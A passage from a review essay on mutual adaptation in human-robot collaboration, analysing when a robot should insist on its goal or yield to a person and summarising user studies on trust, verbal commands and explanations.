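The drawback of insisting in the table task is delay. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gave the two goals rewards of 20 and 15, with zero everywhere else and a discount factor of 0.9. These numbers make it possible to calculate the same kind of threshold.

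Let $V$ be the value of insisting for as long as it takes with a person whose adaptability the robot knows. One step is lost to the disagreement. After it, the person switches with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the robot is back where it started:

$$V = \gamma\,\big[\alpha R_1 + (1-\alpha)V\big],$$

where $R_1$ is the reward for the better goal and $R_2$ the reward for the other. Giving way at once is worth $R_2$. Insisting is better if

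$$\alpha > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,R_2}{\gamma\,(R_1-R_2)},$$

and with 20, 15 and 0.9 the right-hand side is $1.5/4.5 = 1/3$.

This is close to the bottle threshold of 0.32, but only by coincidence of the numbers chosen. Both thresholds separate 0 and 0.25 from 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the five-level scale. For these two tasks, at least, finer differences between people matter little once the robot knows which side of the threshold they are on.

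A robot that doesn't know $\alpha$ can't wait indefinitely, because someone with $\alpha = 0$ would hold the table still forever. In the simulations with these rewards, the robot yielded to such a person when it could influence them only through its movements.

### The size of the penalty

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested how much the behaviour depends on the exact value of $C$ by simulating the bottle task 10,000 times at each setting. With a penalty weaker than −0.32, the robot ignored the user and always went to the right bottle. With a penalty of −0.45 or stronger, it almost always ended at the bottle the user preferred, however adaptable they were. In between, its performance fell in a few steps as the penalty grew stronger, and the results did not change within the ranges −0.33 to −0.35 and −0.38 to −0.44.

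A change of only 0.13 in the penalty therefore separates a robot that always insists from one that nearly always yields, on a task where the bottles are worth 11 and 10. The researchers used a penalty of −0.32 with human participants, which made the robot as insistent as it can be while still yielding to anyone. With a slightly smaller penalty, the adaptive robot would have behaved just like the fixed one.

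The change at this end is probably abrupt because the bottles are close. In the simplified task, the robot begins to yield after one refusal when the penalty passes 0.34 on a five-step path, or 0.29 on a six-step path. Below that value, it reaches the bottle before the penalties outweigh the gain. A longer path would make the change more gradual. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, the robot would oppose the person twice and then yield.

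At the other end, the limit is 0.5 under the simplified rule, where a first test stops being worthwhile, and a little lower in the simulations. Even past this point, adaptable users did slightly better than stubborn ones. The robot was trying to follow them, but they sometimes switched because they took a forward move as a sign that it was heading right.

Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the policy is particularly sensitive to the penalty $C$ and suggest letting it vary with the state of the task. A designer could, for instance, raise $C$ near the end, so that the robot would not carry on to the right bottle just because it was close. But the designer would then have to set several values, and even one is hard to set.

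### The gap between the rewards

The threshold of 0.32 in the long bottle task is the penalty divided by the reward gap. If the right bottle were worth 10.5 instead of 11, the threshold would double to 0.64. A first test would then be worth $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.32 = -0.07$, so the robot would follow everyone without testing them. If the right bottle were worth 13, the threshold would drop to 0.11, and the robot would disagree up to four times before giving way. It seems reasonable for a robot to insist more when more is at stake, provided that it has judged the stakes correctly.

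Mahmud and colleagues leave the stakes out of this decision. Their co-transportation robot hands over the lead at the same level of stubbornness however much better its own route is. Before the handover, the robot chooses the route with the lowest value of

$$(1-\phi)\,J + \phi\,\tilde{J},$$

where $\phi$ is the stubbornness, $J$ is the robot's own cost for the route and $\tilde J$ is its estimate of the cost as the person sees it. As $\phi$ rises, the robot gradually gives more weight to the person's view. It can therefore settle on a compromise route before it stops leading, which the bottle robot can't do with only two goals.

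For the bottles, only the difference between the rewards matters, apart from discounting. For the table, the size of the rewards matters too, because a delay also reduces the value of the worse goal. With rewards of 11 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.10. With rewards of 110 and 109, the difference is the same, but losing one step reduces the reward by about 1.1, and the robot should give way at once to anyone who disagrees. A designer who adds a large bonus for finishing the task makes the robot more yielding, perhaps unintentionally.

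### The discount factor

In the table task, the discount factor is the only source of impatience. The next table uses the rewards of 20 and 15.

| Discount factor | Adaptability above which insisting pays |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 or lower | Insisting never pays |

With a discount factor of 0.75, a one-step delay reduces a reward of 20 to 15, so waiting is not worthwhile even if the partner is certain to switch at the next step. With a factor of 1, a delay would not reduce the reward, and the robot would have no reason to yield to anyone who might ever switch.

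Discounting also makes the bottle robot more willing to yield, but for a different reason, because the penalties come early and the reward comes at the end. If the right bottle is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, the extra point is worth 0.90 at the start, and the adaptability above which the robot insists rises from 0.31 to about 0.35. With a factor of 0.9, the extra point is worth only 0.35, and that threshold rises to about 0.91.

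### The starting belief

A robot that begins with equal weight on every level of adaptability expects an even chance of success, so a first test is worthwhile. A different starting belief can stop it from ever testing. Suppose it expects 75% of people to have $\alpha = 0$ and 25% to have $\alpha = 1$. Its mean estimate of $\alpha$ is then 0.25 and a first test is worth −0.07, so it follows everyone to the left bottle, even though a quarter of them would have switched the first time it moved right.

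Such a robot also never finds out whether its starting belief was wrong, because it sees only agreement. A robot that starts out overestimating people's adaptability disagrees too much at first, but each refusal corrects its estimate. Learning the starting belief from earlier participants, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did, should help as long as new users resemble them. If they don't, and a single disagreement does little harm in the task, it seems safer for designers to overestimate adaptability than to underestimate it.

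### Memory length

In the table task, too short a memory can make the robot insist with a stubborn partner, since it can mistake a return to their old direction for a switch. For the bottles, memory length mainly affects how clearly the person sees the robot's intention. If the person gives a probability $p$ to the robot heading right, the expected penalty for one more move is $0.32p$ and the chance that they switch is $\alpha p$. The value of the move, on a long path, is

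$$p\,(\alpha - 0.32).$$

A longer memory lets several moves to the right build up a higher $p$. This brings about the same outcome sooner, but it can't make a bad test good. According to the formula, open disagreement becomes better than ambiguity at $\alpha = 0.32$.

Remembering past steps takes little computation in the bottle task because the robot has only three moves to choose from. Remembering one step gives 3 possible histories, and remembering three gives 27. An arm with 20 possible moves would have 8,000 three-step histories for each of its positions. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest summarising the history by a few features in such cases.

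### The length of a time step

The penalty applies at every step, so a designer who shortens the time step has to reduce $C$ in proportion. The designer also has to adjust the adaptability, because it is a probability per step.

Suppose someone has a 50% chance of switching in each half-second of disagreement. In quarter-second steps, the same person has $\alpha = 0.29$, since $0.71 \times 0.71$ is about 0.5. If $C$ stays at −0.32, this person falls below the long-path threshold, and the robot yields where it would have insisted with half-second steps. If the designer halves $C$ to −0.16, the robot insists again. For the same reason, the designer would have to raise the discount factor for the table from 0.9 to about 0.95.

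The number of states also grows in proportion to the number of steps. Nikolaidis and colleagues consider this an acceptable way to approximate continuous movement. The greater risk is probably that someone shortens the step for smoother control without realising that this also changes how readily the robot gives way.

### The person's tolerance

The co-transportation model uses the tolerance $\eta$ in place of adaptability. Mahmud and colleagues estimated it for 20 people, who watched videos of a robot leading the way past obstacles and said when they would stop following it. The researchers then simulated a sensitive person ($\eta = 5$), a medium one (10.5) and a tolerant one (15) in four environments. The results for two of the environments show that more tolerance helps in jumps rather than gradually.

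| Average cost by the robot's measure | Environment 2 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot follows from the start | 1,963 | 2,280 |
| Sensitive person | 1,895 | 2,214 |
| Medium person | 1,888 | 1,767 |
| Tolerant person | 1,587 | 1,767 |

In one run in Environment 4, the tolerant person followed the robot for 66 steps and the medium one for 42, but both finished on the robot's route, so the extra patience didn't change the outcome. In Environment 2, only the tolerant person followed the robot long enough to adopt its route.

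These costs leave out the person's discomfort, and the comparison doesn't include a robot that leads from start to finish, which might well have had the lowest cost. So the simulations show how much route quality the robot loses by handing over early, but they can't show that handing over at the threshold is the right compromise.

### What happens at the extremes

The model can reproduce both of the simpler robots. If its designers fix $\alpha$ at 0 and make the two bottles equally valuable, the robot gains nothing by disagreeing and assumes it cannot change the person's goal, so it infers which bottle the person wants and goes there. Nikolaidis and colleagues used these settings for the one-way adaptation condition in their experiment. Both changes are necessary, because with $\alpha$ fixed at 0 but rewards of 11 and 10, the robot would still overrule people when it was three steps or fewer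 from the right bottle.

The robot always insists if $C$ is set to 0. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 has the same effect, provided the penalty for disagreement is small enough. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the robot expects every person to switch after the next clear move, no matter how often they have refused. But if the penalty for one disagreement were larger than the difference in reward between the bottles, then on a long path it would not be worth opposing even someone who was certain to switch.

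In the table task, a robot with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 would always expect its partner to switch to the robot's goal at the next step, so with a stubborn partner the table would never move. A person using a joystick can override the robot's wrong estimate only if the robot responds to their input, but a person at the table can refuse to turn.

Mun and colleagues built the two extremes into one setting, $\beta$. Their planner minimises

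$$\beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}},$$

where the first cost falls when the driver can't tell whether the robot car will yield and the second falls when they can. The transparent car in their driving study had $\beta = 0$ and the unpredictable one $\beta = 1$. In simulation, drivers made about 22% less progress along the lane at $\beta = 1$, which means that they let the car in more often. Avoiding collisions and completing the merge are not part of this trade-off, because the planner in effect rules out any sequence of actions that does badly on them.

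The car that alternates between the two modes uses $\beta = 1$ when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when its estimate of the driver's belief that it will yield exceeds 0.7, and $\beta = 0$ otherwise. With this car, the simulated drivers' progress fell between their progress under the two fixed settings. Mun and colleagues did not try values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it is unclear whether changing $\beta$ would alter the car's behaviour gradually or mostly within a narrow range, as changing the penalty did in the bottle task.

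## What the experiments found about performance and trust

Simulated people switch goals with whatever probability their designers give them, so they can't show how many real people will follow a robot that contradicts them, or what those people will think of it afterwards. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, participants were asked to turn the table with HERB in an online simulation. In the second, they steered a real arm towards one of the two bottles. In both, slightly more than half of the people who worked with the adaptive robot finished at the robot's goal.

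### Turning the table online

The participants came from Mechanical Turk and earned $0.50 each. They first chose which way to turn the table. To make Goal B, the worse goal, more attractive, the researchers told them the table was already turned slightly counterclockwise, so that Goal B looked closer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks, and anyone who still chose Goal A, because there would have been no conflict to study. The remaining 69 people each worked with one of three robots.

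The fixed robot turned the table towards Goal A until the participant did the same. The mutual-adaptation robot also started towards Goal A, but gave way if it estimated that the participant was unlikely to switch. Participants with either robot did the task twice.

The third robot used cross-training, a method that Nikolaidis and Julie Shah published in 2013. In the forward phase, the robot follows an initial policy, which in this experiment led to Goal A. In the rotation phase, the person and the robot swap roles, and the person demonstrates what they would like the robot to do. The robot then updates its reward function to match the demonstration, computes a new policy and repeats the task with the person. It learns what the person wants, but it has no model of how the person might change their mind.

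In the final run, 13 of the 23 people in the mutual-adaptation group (57%) finished at Goal A, compared with 6 of the 23 in the cross-training group (26%, p = 0.036). Everyone in the fixed group finished at Goal A, since the table would not move otherwise.

The sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 50. The p-value also depends on the choice of test, and a standard correction for small counts would raise it to about 0.07. The 57% figure seems fairly reliable because the repeated-trials and hallway studies found similar shares (47% and 48%), although neither had a comparison group.

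Cross-training is an odd method to compare against, because it works as intended when a person demonstrates Goal B and the robot then helps them reach it. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that cross-training has benefits their experiment did not measure, such as less idle time for people who work with a physical robot. Unlike the mutual-adaptation robot, it also doesn't need a list of strategies with a rating for each.

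### Ratings of the table robots

Participants rated their robot on five-point scales. The mutual-adaptation group agreed more strongly than the fixed group that HERB was trustworthy (p = 0.048). The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought they had collaborated with HERB. The trust result is only just significant and would not remain so after correcting for testing three statements.

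Participants' comments were consistent with the trust ratings. In the fixed group, 20% of people were negative about the robot's behaviour, and one wrote that HERB "was poorly designed". In the mutual-adaptation group, 26% noticed that the robot had tried to anticipate their moves or had understood which way they wanted to go. Trust in the fixed robot also tended to be lower among people who seemed less adaptable (r = 0.452, p = 0.091), while trust in the mutual-adaptation robot showed no such pattern (r = −0.066). This would fit with stubborn people resenting a robot that never yields, but the correlation for the fixed robot is not statistically significant.

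The researchers compared the mutual-adaptation robot with cross-training using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out one average being lower than the other by more than a chosen margin, here half a point. The mutual-adaptation robot passed on all five ratings tested: satisfaction with its performance, its intelligence, its trustworthiness, the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration. The last three results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

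This is better evidence than failing to find a difference. But the cross-training robot had also opposed its partners, because it turned towards Goal A throughout the forward phase. So the test doesn't show that people trust a mutually adaptive robot about as much as one that follows them from the start.

### Steering a real arm

The second experiment did include a robot that followed people from the start. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people from the local community. Each person practised with the joystick in two training sessions and then chose which of the two bottles the arm should grab first, and the researchers made the other bottle the optimal goal. Each participant did the task three times with one robot and then filled in a questionnaire. Those who had changed their strategy explained why in a recorded interview.

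The first group worked with a robot that followed the fixed policy, the second with a robot that used one-way adaptation, and the third with a robot that used mutual adaptation.

| Robot | People | Reached the optimal bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 18 | Everyone, in all three trials |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | 9 in the last trial, 12 at least once |
| One-way adaptation | 17 | 2 at least once |

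The other 15 people in the one-way group steered to their own bottle every time. Only one of the people who changed goals in the mutual-adaptation group gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. The contrast between the two groups is probably the strongest evidence in either experiment that a robot can change a person's goal by moving towards a different one.

Three people in the mutual-adaptation group reached the optimal bottle in an earlier trial but not in the last. They may have learned that the arm would give way, as many people did in the later study that combined the table and the hallway, or they may have wanted to try both bottles.

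The researchers measured performance as the average reward over the three trials, so someone who reached the optimal bottle once scored 10.33 and someone who reached it every time scored 11. The fixed robot's group scored higher than the mutual-adaptation group (p < 0.001), which scored higher than the one-way group (p = 0.001).

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected trust to follow the opposite order, with the one-way robot first, the mutual-adaptation robot second and the fixed robot last. As they expected, participants trusted the mutual-adaptation robot (average rating 3.94 out of 5) more than the fixed one (p = 0.010). Participants also rated their collaboration with the mutual-adaptation robot more highly (p = 0.017). The one-way robot's ratings were higher than the mutual-adaptation robot's, but not significantly.

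### What the performance scores measure

Most of the performance result follows from the task's design. The fixed robot gets the highest possible score by definition, and a robot that follows the participant scores 10 unless the participant changes their mind. The researchers only had to find out where the mutual-adaptation robot would score between the two.

The better bottle had no advantage for the participants, and the ranking would have been reversed if they had picked the other one. No bottle fell, and nobody had to redo the task. Participants in the table experiment did not experience HERB's better view of the door either, although a few guessed that the robot wanted to face the door.

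The experiments therefore measured how readily people give way to a robot, not how readily they accept a good suggestion. More people might have switched if they could have seen the advantage. But they also had little reason to keep a bottle they had picked a few minutes earlier at a researcher's request, and they might resist more over something they cared about.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* describes an earlier study in which users could adjust how a robot combined its commands with theirs. Even after trying the optimal setting, they chose ones that performed worse. Someone who steers back to the bottle worth 10 may likewise want something that the reward doesn't include.

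The missing advantage also affects the trust ratings. One of the two trust statements was "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". When the robot arm went to what seemed to be the wrong bottle, participants could judge it only against their own choice. A fixed robot with a visible reason for its choice might have earned more trust than this one did.

### How much the trust ratings show

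Nikolaidis and colleagues report telling participants in the two adaptive conditions, but not the fixed group, that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Yet the fixed robot ignored everybody's inputs, and people who hadn't been warned could easily have concluded that it was broken. Some of the gap in trust between the fixed and mutual-adaptation robots may therefore come from the instructions.

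The comparison between mutual and one-way adaptation doesn't have this problem, since both groups heard the warning. The warning alone can't explain why people switched bottles, because only two people in the one-way group did so. It may still have made people more willing to follow the arm when it did move the other way.

People may have trusted the two robots differently even though the arm study found no significant difference in trust between these two groups. With groups of 16 and 17, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 points or more on the five-point scale, assuming that ratings of the one-way robot varied as much as those of the mutual-adaptation robot. It could easily have missed a half-point loss of trust. Unlike the table study, the arm study did not include a non-inferiority test, and with these numbers it might well have failed one.

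Both experiments were also short, and participants rated trust only at the end. The argument for yielding is that people who lose trust in a robot will stop using it. Nobody in these experiments could stop using the robot and still finish the task, so the experiments found lower trust ratings but could not test whether people who trusted the robot less would stop using it.

### Later work on mutual adaptation

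The table experiment was large for its field. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* lists it with 69 participants, alongside a navigation study with 7 and a marble-maze study with 2.

Ajmera and Javed (2019), in *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction*, proposed adding the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model to a web page for driving a telepresence robot. The robot would suggest the better way round an obstacle and comply if the user insisted on the other. They built the web page but had not finished the adaptive part, and they left user studies for later.

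Mahmud and colleagues built a different model of mutual adaptation, but they did not test it on people and robots working together either. Their participants only watched videos, and the improvement in team performance came from simulations. The researchers name the lack of physical interaction as a limitation and plan to study people and robots carrying something together.

### Robots that refuse or overrule people

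Other recent experiments put people in a similar position but use different models, or none. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) had 20 people work on dot-to-dot puzzles while sitting inside a taped line. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, needed to cross the line to "scan" their progress. It asked permission first in two conditions and entered without asking in the other two. It explained itself in only one condition of each pair. Every participant experienced all four conditions, while an experimenter secretly or openly controlled the robot from nearby.

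Trust was much lower when the robot decided for itself (p < 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.491). One participant hesitated to show the robot the puzzle because it had crossed the line anyway, and said, "I was offended". Others found the explanation useless because it came after the robot had crossed.

The robot had the same goal in all four conditions, so people were reacting to how it pursued that goal. The robot in the bottle experiment moves towards its own goal without asking and waits to see what the person does, which is closer to the conditions that people trusted less. However, Welzel and colleagues had told participants that no robot should cross the line, so a robot that crossed it was also breaking a rule. Participants in the bottle experiment had instead heard that the arm might not follow their inputs, which could be one reason why trust in the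 mutual-adaptation arm stayed fairly high.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 participants play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Some fires required both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with one of these fires because it was escorting someone out of the building, which the player could not see. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both cases.

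The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points in the game.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered further than it did without an explanation, and the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). Results from a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, were less clear. Scores fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. Only the drop without an explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops were nearly the same size.

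These results may explain why the explanations seemed not to work in the study by Welzel and colleagues, who measured trust immediately after each encounter. Webb and colleagues also found little benefit at that point. A single measurement can also miss large changes in trust. In Webb and colleagues' ratings, trust almost halved and then mostly recovered within one game, and a questionnaire at the end of three trials with the arm would not have detected such a dip.

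In the driving study by Mun and colleagues, people trusted a robot less if it sometimes opposed them. They rated a car that switched between accommodating them and keeping them unsure what it would do as less predictable than one that always accommodated them (a median of 4 out of 7 against 6, p = 0.003). Their median rating for feeling tense or uneasy was also higher with the switching car, at 5 against 3.

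This seems to contradict the bottle experiment, where mutual adaptation did not significantly reduce trust compared with following the person. Differences in design could explain this. Each driver met each of the three cars 20 times and could compare them directly, whereas each bottle participant saw one robot three times. The drivers also lost something they wanted when the car pushed in. And the trust statement was about whether the car behaved safely, which matters more in a merge than at a table with two bottles. The bottle result may not hold when people have more at stake or more to compare the robot with.

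### Opposition by mistake

A person who feels a robot arm pull the wrong way can't tell whether the robot has a different goal or has misread theirs. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, the robot had no goal of its own, and conflicts came from errors in inferring the person's goal. The 25 participants did two tasks with six interfaces, four of which showed or announced what the robot had inferred. Only two people in one task and one in the other preferred assistance without such feedback. Most chose a visual display, but they wanted the robot's full list of guesses when shelving groceries and only its best guess when sorting recycling on a cluttered table.

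The touch feedback in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* reduced disagreement most when the goal changed partway through.

The arm in the 2017 experiment showed its goal only by moving. Repeating the experiment with a display of the goal could show how much people distrusted the fixed robot because it overruled them and how much because they didn't know what it was doing. Mistakes and overruling need different remedies, because a display lets people correct a mistake but only tells them sooner that a fixed robot won't adapt to their preference.

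### People who depend on the robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues present the arm as a technology for people with upper-limb disabilities, but they do not report testing it with them. Javdani and colleagues used able-bodied participants in their feeding study. Both the help and the interference would matter more to someone who relies on such an arm every day. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025) cites research finding that wheelchair-mounted arms increase independence and quality of life. The arms can also be very slow. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024) cites an interview in which an expert user said the arm could take up to 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and lift it to their mouth.

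At that speed, a few steps in the wrong direction are a burden, and a trip to the wrong object is a serious one. Such a user might be glad of a robot that can identify a better grasp, but they might also be much angrier than a volunteer if it set off towards food they didn't want. The researchers chose the penalty of −0.32 per step for people with a free hand and a few minutes to spare, so we can't infer much about either reaction from it.

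*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* offers some evidence from longer use, with six blind participants using a guide robot in a science museum over three weeks. The researchers question the assumption that such robots should be as autonomous as possible, partly because full autonomy can take away the user's agency and because robots tend to freeze in dense crowds. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* that participants kept deciding from moment to moment whether to follow the robot or act on their own.

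This robot did not try to persuade anyone to change destination, so the study can't show how its users would react if it did. But a fixed probability of following the robot describes their behaviour poorly, because the same person would follow it in one situation and take over in the next. A robot that treated each takeover as stubbornness would soon stop offering guidance the person still wanted.

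## Other models of how a person changes: learning, commands and trust

A person may resist a robot or take over from it for reasons other than stubbornness. They may not know what the robot can do, may not have understood what it was trying to do, or may not trust it with a fragile object. The adaptability α combines all of these reasons into one probability of switching. In 2017 and 2018, Nikolaidis and several groups of co-authors modelled them separately, and the resulting robots behave quite differently from one that simply insists or yields.

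### Learning from the robot's failures

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who wants the same result as the robot but is mistaken about what it can do. The two clear a table together over three rounds. The person can put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins and empty a bottle of water. The robot arm can stay idle or move one or both of two bottles to a red bin.

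At the start, the person doesn't know two things about the arm. The arm can't detect where a green bin stands, so it may push that bin on its way to the closest bottle and knock the blue bin and the cups off the table. Its motors also can't lift the far bottle unless someone has emptied it. The reward for a round is the number of objects in the bins at the end.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
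|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In each round, the robot chooses a row and the person responds with the action they think is best. At first they only clear the cups, because they have seen no reason to do more. After the round, with probability $q$, they learn the true payoffs in the row the robot chose. Otherwise they learn nothing. Someone who has seen the bin fall will move it next time, but still won't know about the heavy bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues use α for this probability too, although it describes how readily people learn rather than how willing they are to follow.

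They set $q$ to 0.9. The next table gives the expected rewards for four plans.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closest bottle throughout | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Both bottles throughout | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Closest bottle, then both twice | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The robot does best by going for both bottles at once, even though it expects to fail and earn nothing in the first round. The person then has a 90% chance of learning to empty the bottle, which makes the second round worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. The robot needs later rounds to make up for earning nothing in the first. Over only two rounds, it would earn 3.6 by trying for both bottles and 4 by staying idle. With three rounds, idling is also better if the person's chance of learning, $q$, is below about 0.63.

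The last plan in the table comes from a robot with a model of complete adaptation, in which a person who learns anything learns every row. This robot predicts that the person will work out from the falling bin that the far bottle is too heavy. It starts with the closest bottle because that earns 1 instead of 0, and it predicts a total of 8.56.

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the two robots with 60 people from a university campus. Teams with the row-by-row model earned 42% more on average than teams with the complete-adaptation model. In a second version of the experiment, the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned. In that version, teams with the row-by-row model earned 52% more. The choice of model had a significant effect overall (p < 0.001), but telling the robot whether people had learned made no significant difference.

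People's behaviour mostly explains the gap. With the complete-adaptation robot, six out of ten people left the far bottle full in the second round, because nothing had suggested that its weight mattered. Two of the four who emptied it gave no reason except that there had been enough time. With the row-by-row robot, 73% of people had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, fewer than the assumed 90%. Everyone had learned to by the third.

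The experimenter made this lesson easier by telling people when the robot had failed, showing them an error message about the motors' torque and explaining how torque relates to distance and force. A person at home who saw the arm freeze might not guess that the water was the problem. The size of the gain also depends on whether people learn something different from each failure in the task. In simulations of randomly generated tasks, the row-by-row model still did better over a wide range of task lengths, but its advantage shrank in very long tasks, where people eventually learned everything.

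The robot's planning problem is easy if it can see whether the person has learned a row. Once the person has learned one, the robot should keep choosing the best row they know. If it is worth trying to teach a more valuable row, the robot should do so earlier, when more rounds remain to benefit from it. In this case, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions and rounds. If the robot has to guess what the person has learned, the number of states triples with every extra action, reaching 59,049 for ten actions.

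In this model, a person who leaves the bottle full after one failed attempt may just need to see the failure again. A robot that tracks α, as in the adaptability model, might judge the same person stubborn. However, this model can't represent someone who understands the payoffs and still wants something else. It also lets the robot teach only by acting. A robot that could ask the person to empty the far bottle might have earned 4 in the first round.

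### Commands and explanations

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis and colleagues add speech to the table task. The robot can turn the table as before or say, "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The model gives the person a second hidden number, compliance $c$, the probability that they follow a spoken command. A person who disagrees switches with probability $c$ if the robot's last action was a command, and with probability α if it was a turn. Each number has five possible levels, so the robot has to track 25 combinations.

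The two numbers are separate because people may respond differently to words and movements. To measure the difference, the researchers first collected data from people working with a robot that either only turned the table or also spoke. They estimated each person's compliance as the number of times that person switched divided by the number of commands. Most people switched at the first command, so the robot starts out expecting that a command is more likely to make a person switch than turning the table against them again.

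Suppose a command takes one time step, as a stalled turn does. With rewards of 20 and 15 and a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier threshold of one third then applies to $c$ as well. If someone has $\alpha = 0.25$ and $c = 0.75$, insisting by movement alone is worth 13.8, which is less than the 15 the robot gets by giving way at once, but insisting by command is worth 17.4. A robot that can speak should therefore insist with some people even when a silent robot should give way to them.

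In simulated runs, the robot began by turning the table and gave a verbal command only if the person resisted. This makes sense because a turn makes progress if the person agrees, whereas a command takes time either way. One simulated person ignored both the turns and the command, and the robot gave way.

The robot could also try to make people more adaptable by saying, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." Nikolaidis and colleagues call this a state-conveying action, since it tells the person something about the robot's reasoning without saying which way to turn. In their model, the sentence changes the person's adaptability, α. The researchers estimated the change by having people do the task twice, the second time with the sentence. People whose adaptability was 0.5 or higher became fully adaptable, while some of those with low adaptability didn't change. Part of the change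 could have come from having already worked with the robot.

They then tested three robots with 151 people recruited online.

| What the robot could do | People who switched to its goal |
|---|---|
| Turn the table only | 60% |
| Turn, or say it thinks it knows the best way | 79% |
| Turn, or give a command | 100% |

The robot with commands did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001 against turning alone, p = 0.003 against the explanation). The 100% includes people who switched after a single disagreement and never heard a command, so it doesn't measure compliance alone. The gap between 60% and 79% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With groups of about 50, it would have been barely significant without that correction, so the explanation may well have helped a little.

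People also rated how trustworthy the robot was on a five-point scale. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point found that trust in the robot that gave commands was equivalent to trust in the silent one, but it did not show this for the explaining robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the explaining robot did not retain people's trust, but failing to show that two averages are equivalent doesn't prove that one is lower. Participants' comments are more informative. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether someone had programmed the robot to oppose them.

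The researchers ran a follow-up with 52 people in which the robot said, "I know the best way of doing the task", in case "I think" had made it sound unsure. This time 90% switched, compared with 79% in the earlier study, but the difference was not significant and the trust ratings were similar. Some people still thought the robot was wrong.

This doesn't surprise me, because in both sentences the robot asks the person to accept its authority without giving a reason. The person can't tell from a video of a table whether the robot deserves that authority. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that the sentence may even have offended people. They contrast it with a driving study in which a car gave reasons that drivers could see for themselves, such as "There is an obstacle ahead". Those reasons improved their driving.

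HERB could give the obvious explanation, that it can't see the door when it faces the room. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. In the more recent firefighting game, giving a specific reason for refusing to help did little for trust at first but helped it recover later. A single trust rating might therefore underestimate the benefit of a better explanation.

The perfect score for commands also calls for caution, because participants lost nothing by turning a table the other way, and people doing a paid online task may treat any clear instruction on the screen as part of the job. Several participants made up reasons for the robot's commands, such as that it wanted to see the doorway. Someone who knew the task well and had a reason for their own choice would probably be less willing to comply.

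### Trust that rises and falls

The penalty in the bottle task represents the trust the robot loses by disagreeing. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) instead makes trust part of the hidden state. The robot clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The conflict here is over who should do the job, and a person who steps in overrules the robot.

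| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust $\theta$ runs from 1 to 7. After an outcome $e$, such as a successful lift of a bottle, its new value follows a normal distribution around

$$a_e\,\theta + b_e,$$

where the researchers estimate $a_e$ and $b_e$ from people's answers to a trust questionnaire after every object. Data from 222 people showed trust rising when the robot succeeded and falling when it failed, and staying level or slipping a little when the person stepped in. Failures cost more when trust was high, and successes gained more when it was low.

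Trust affects behaviour through the person's belief that the robot will succeed. If that belief is $p$ for some object, and success and failure are worth $r_S$ and $r_F$, the probability that the person lets the robot continue is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p\,r_S+(1-p)\,r_F)}}.$$

The next table applies this formula to three made-up levels of belief.

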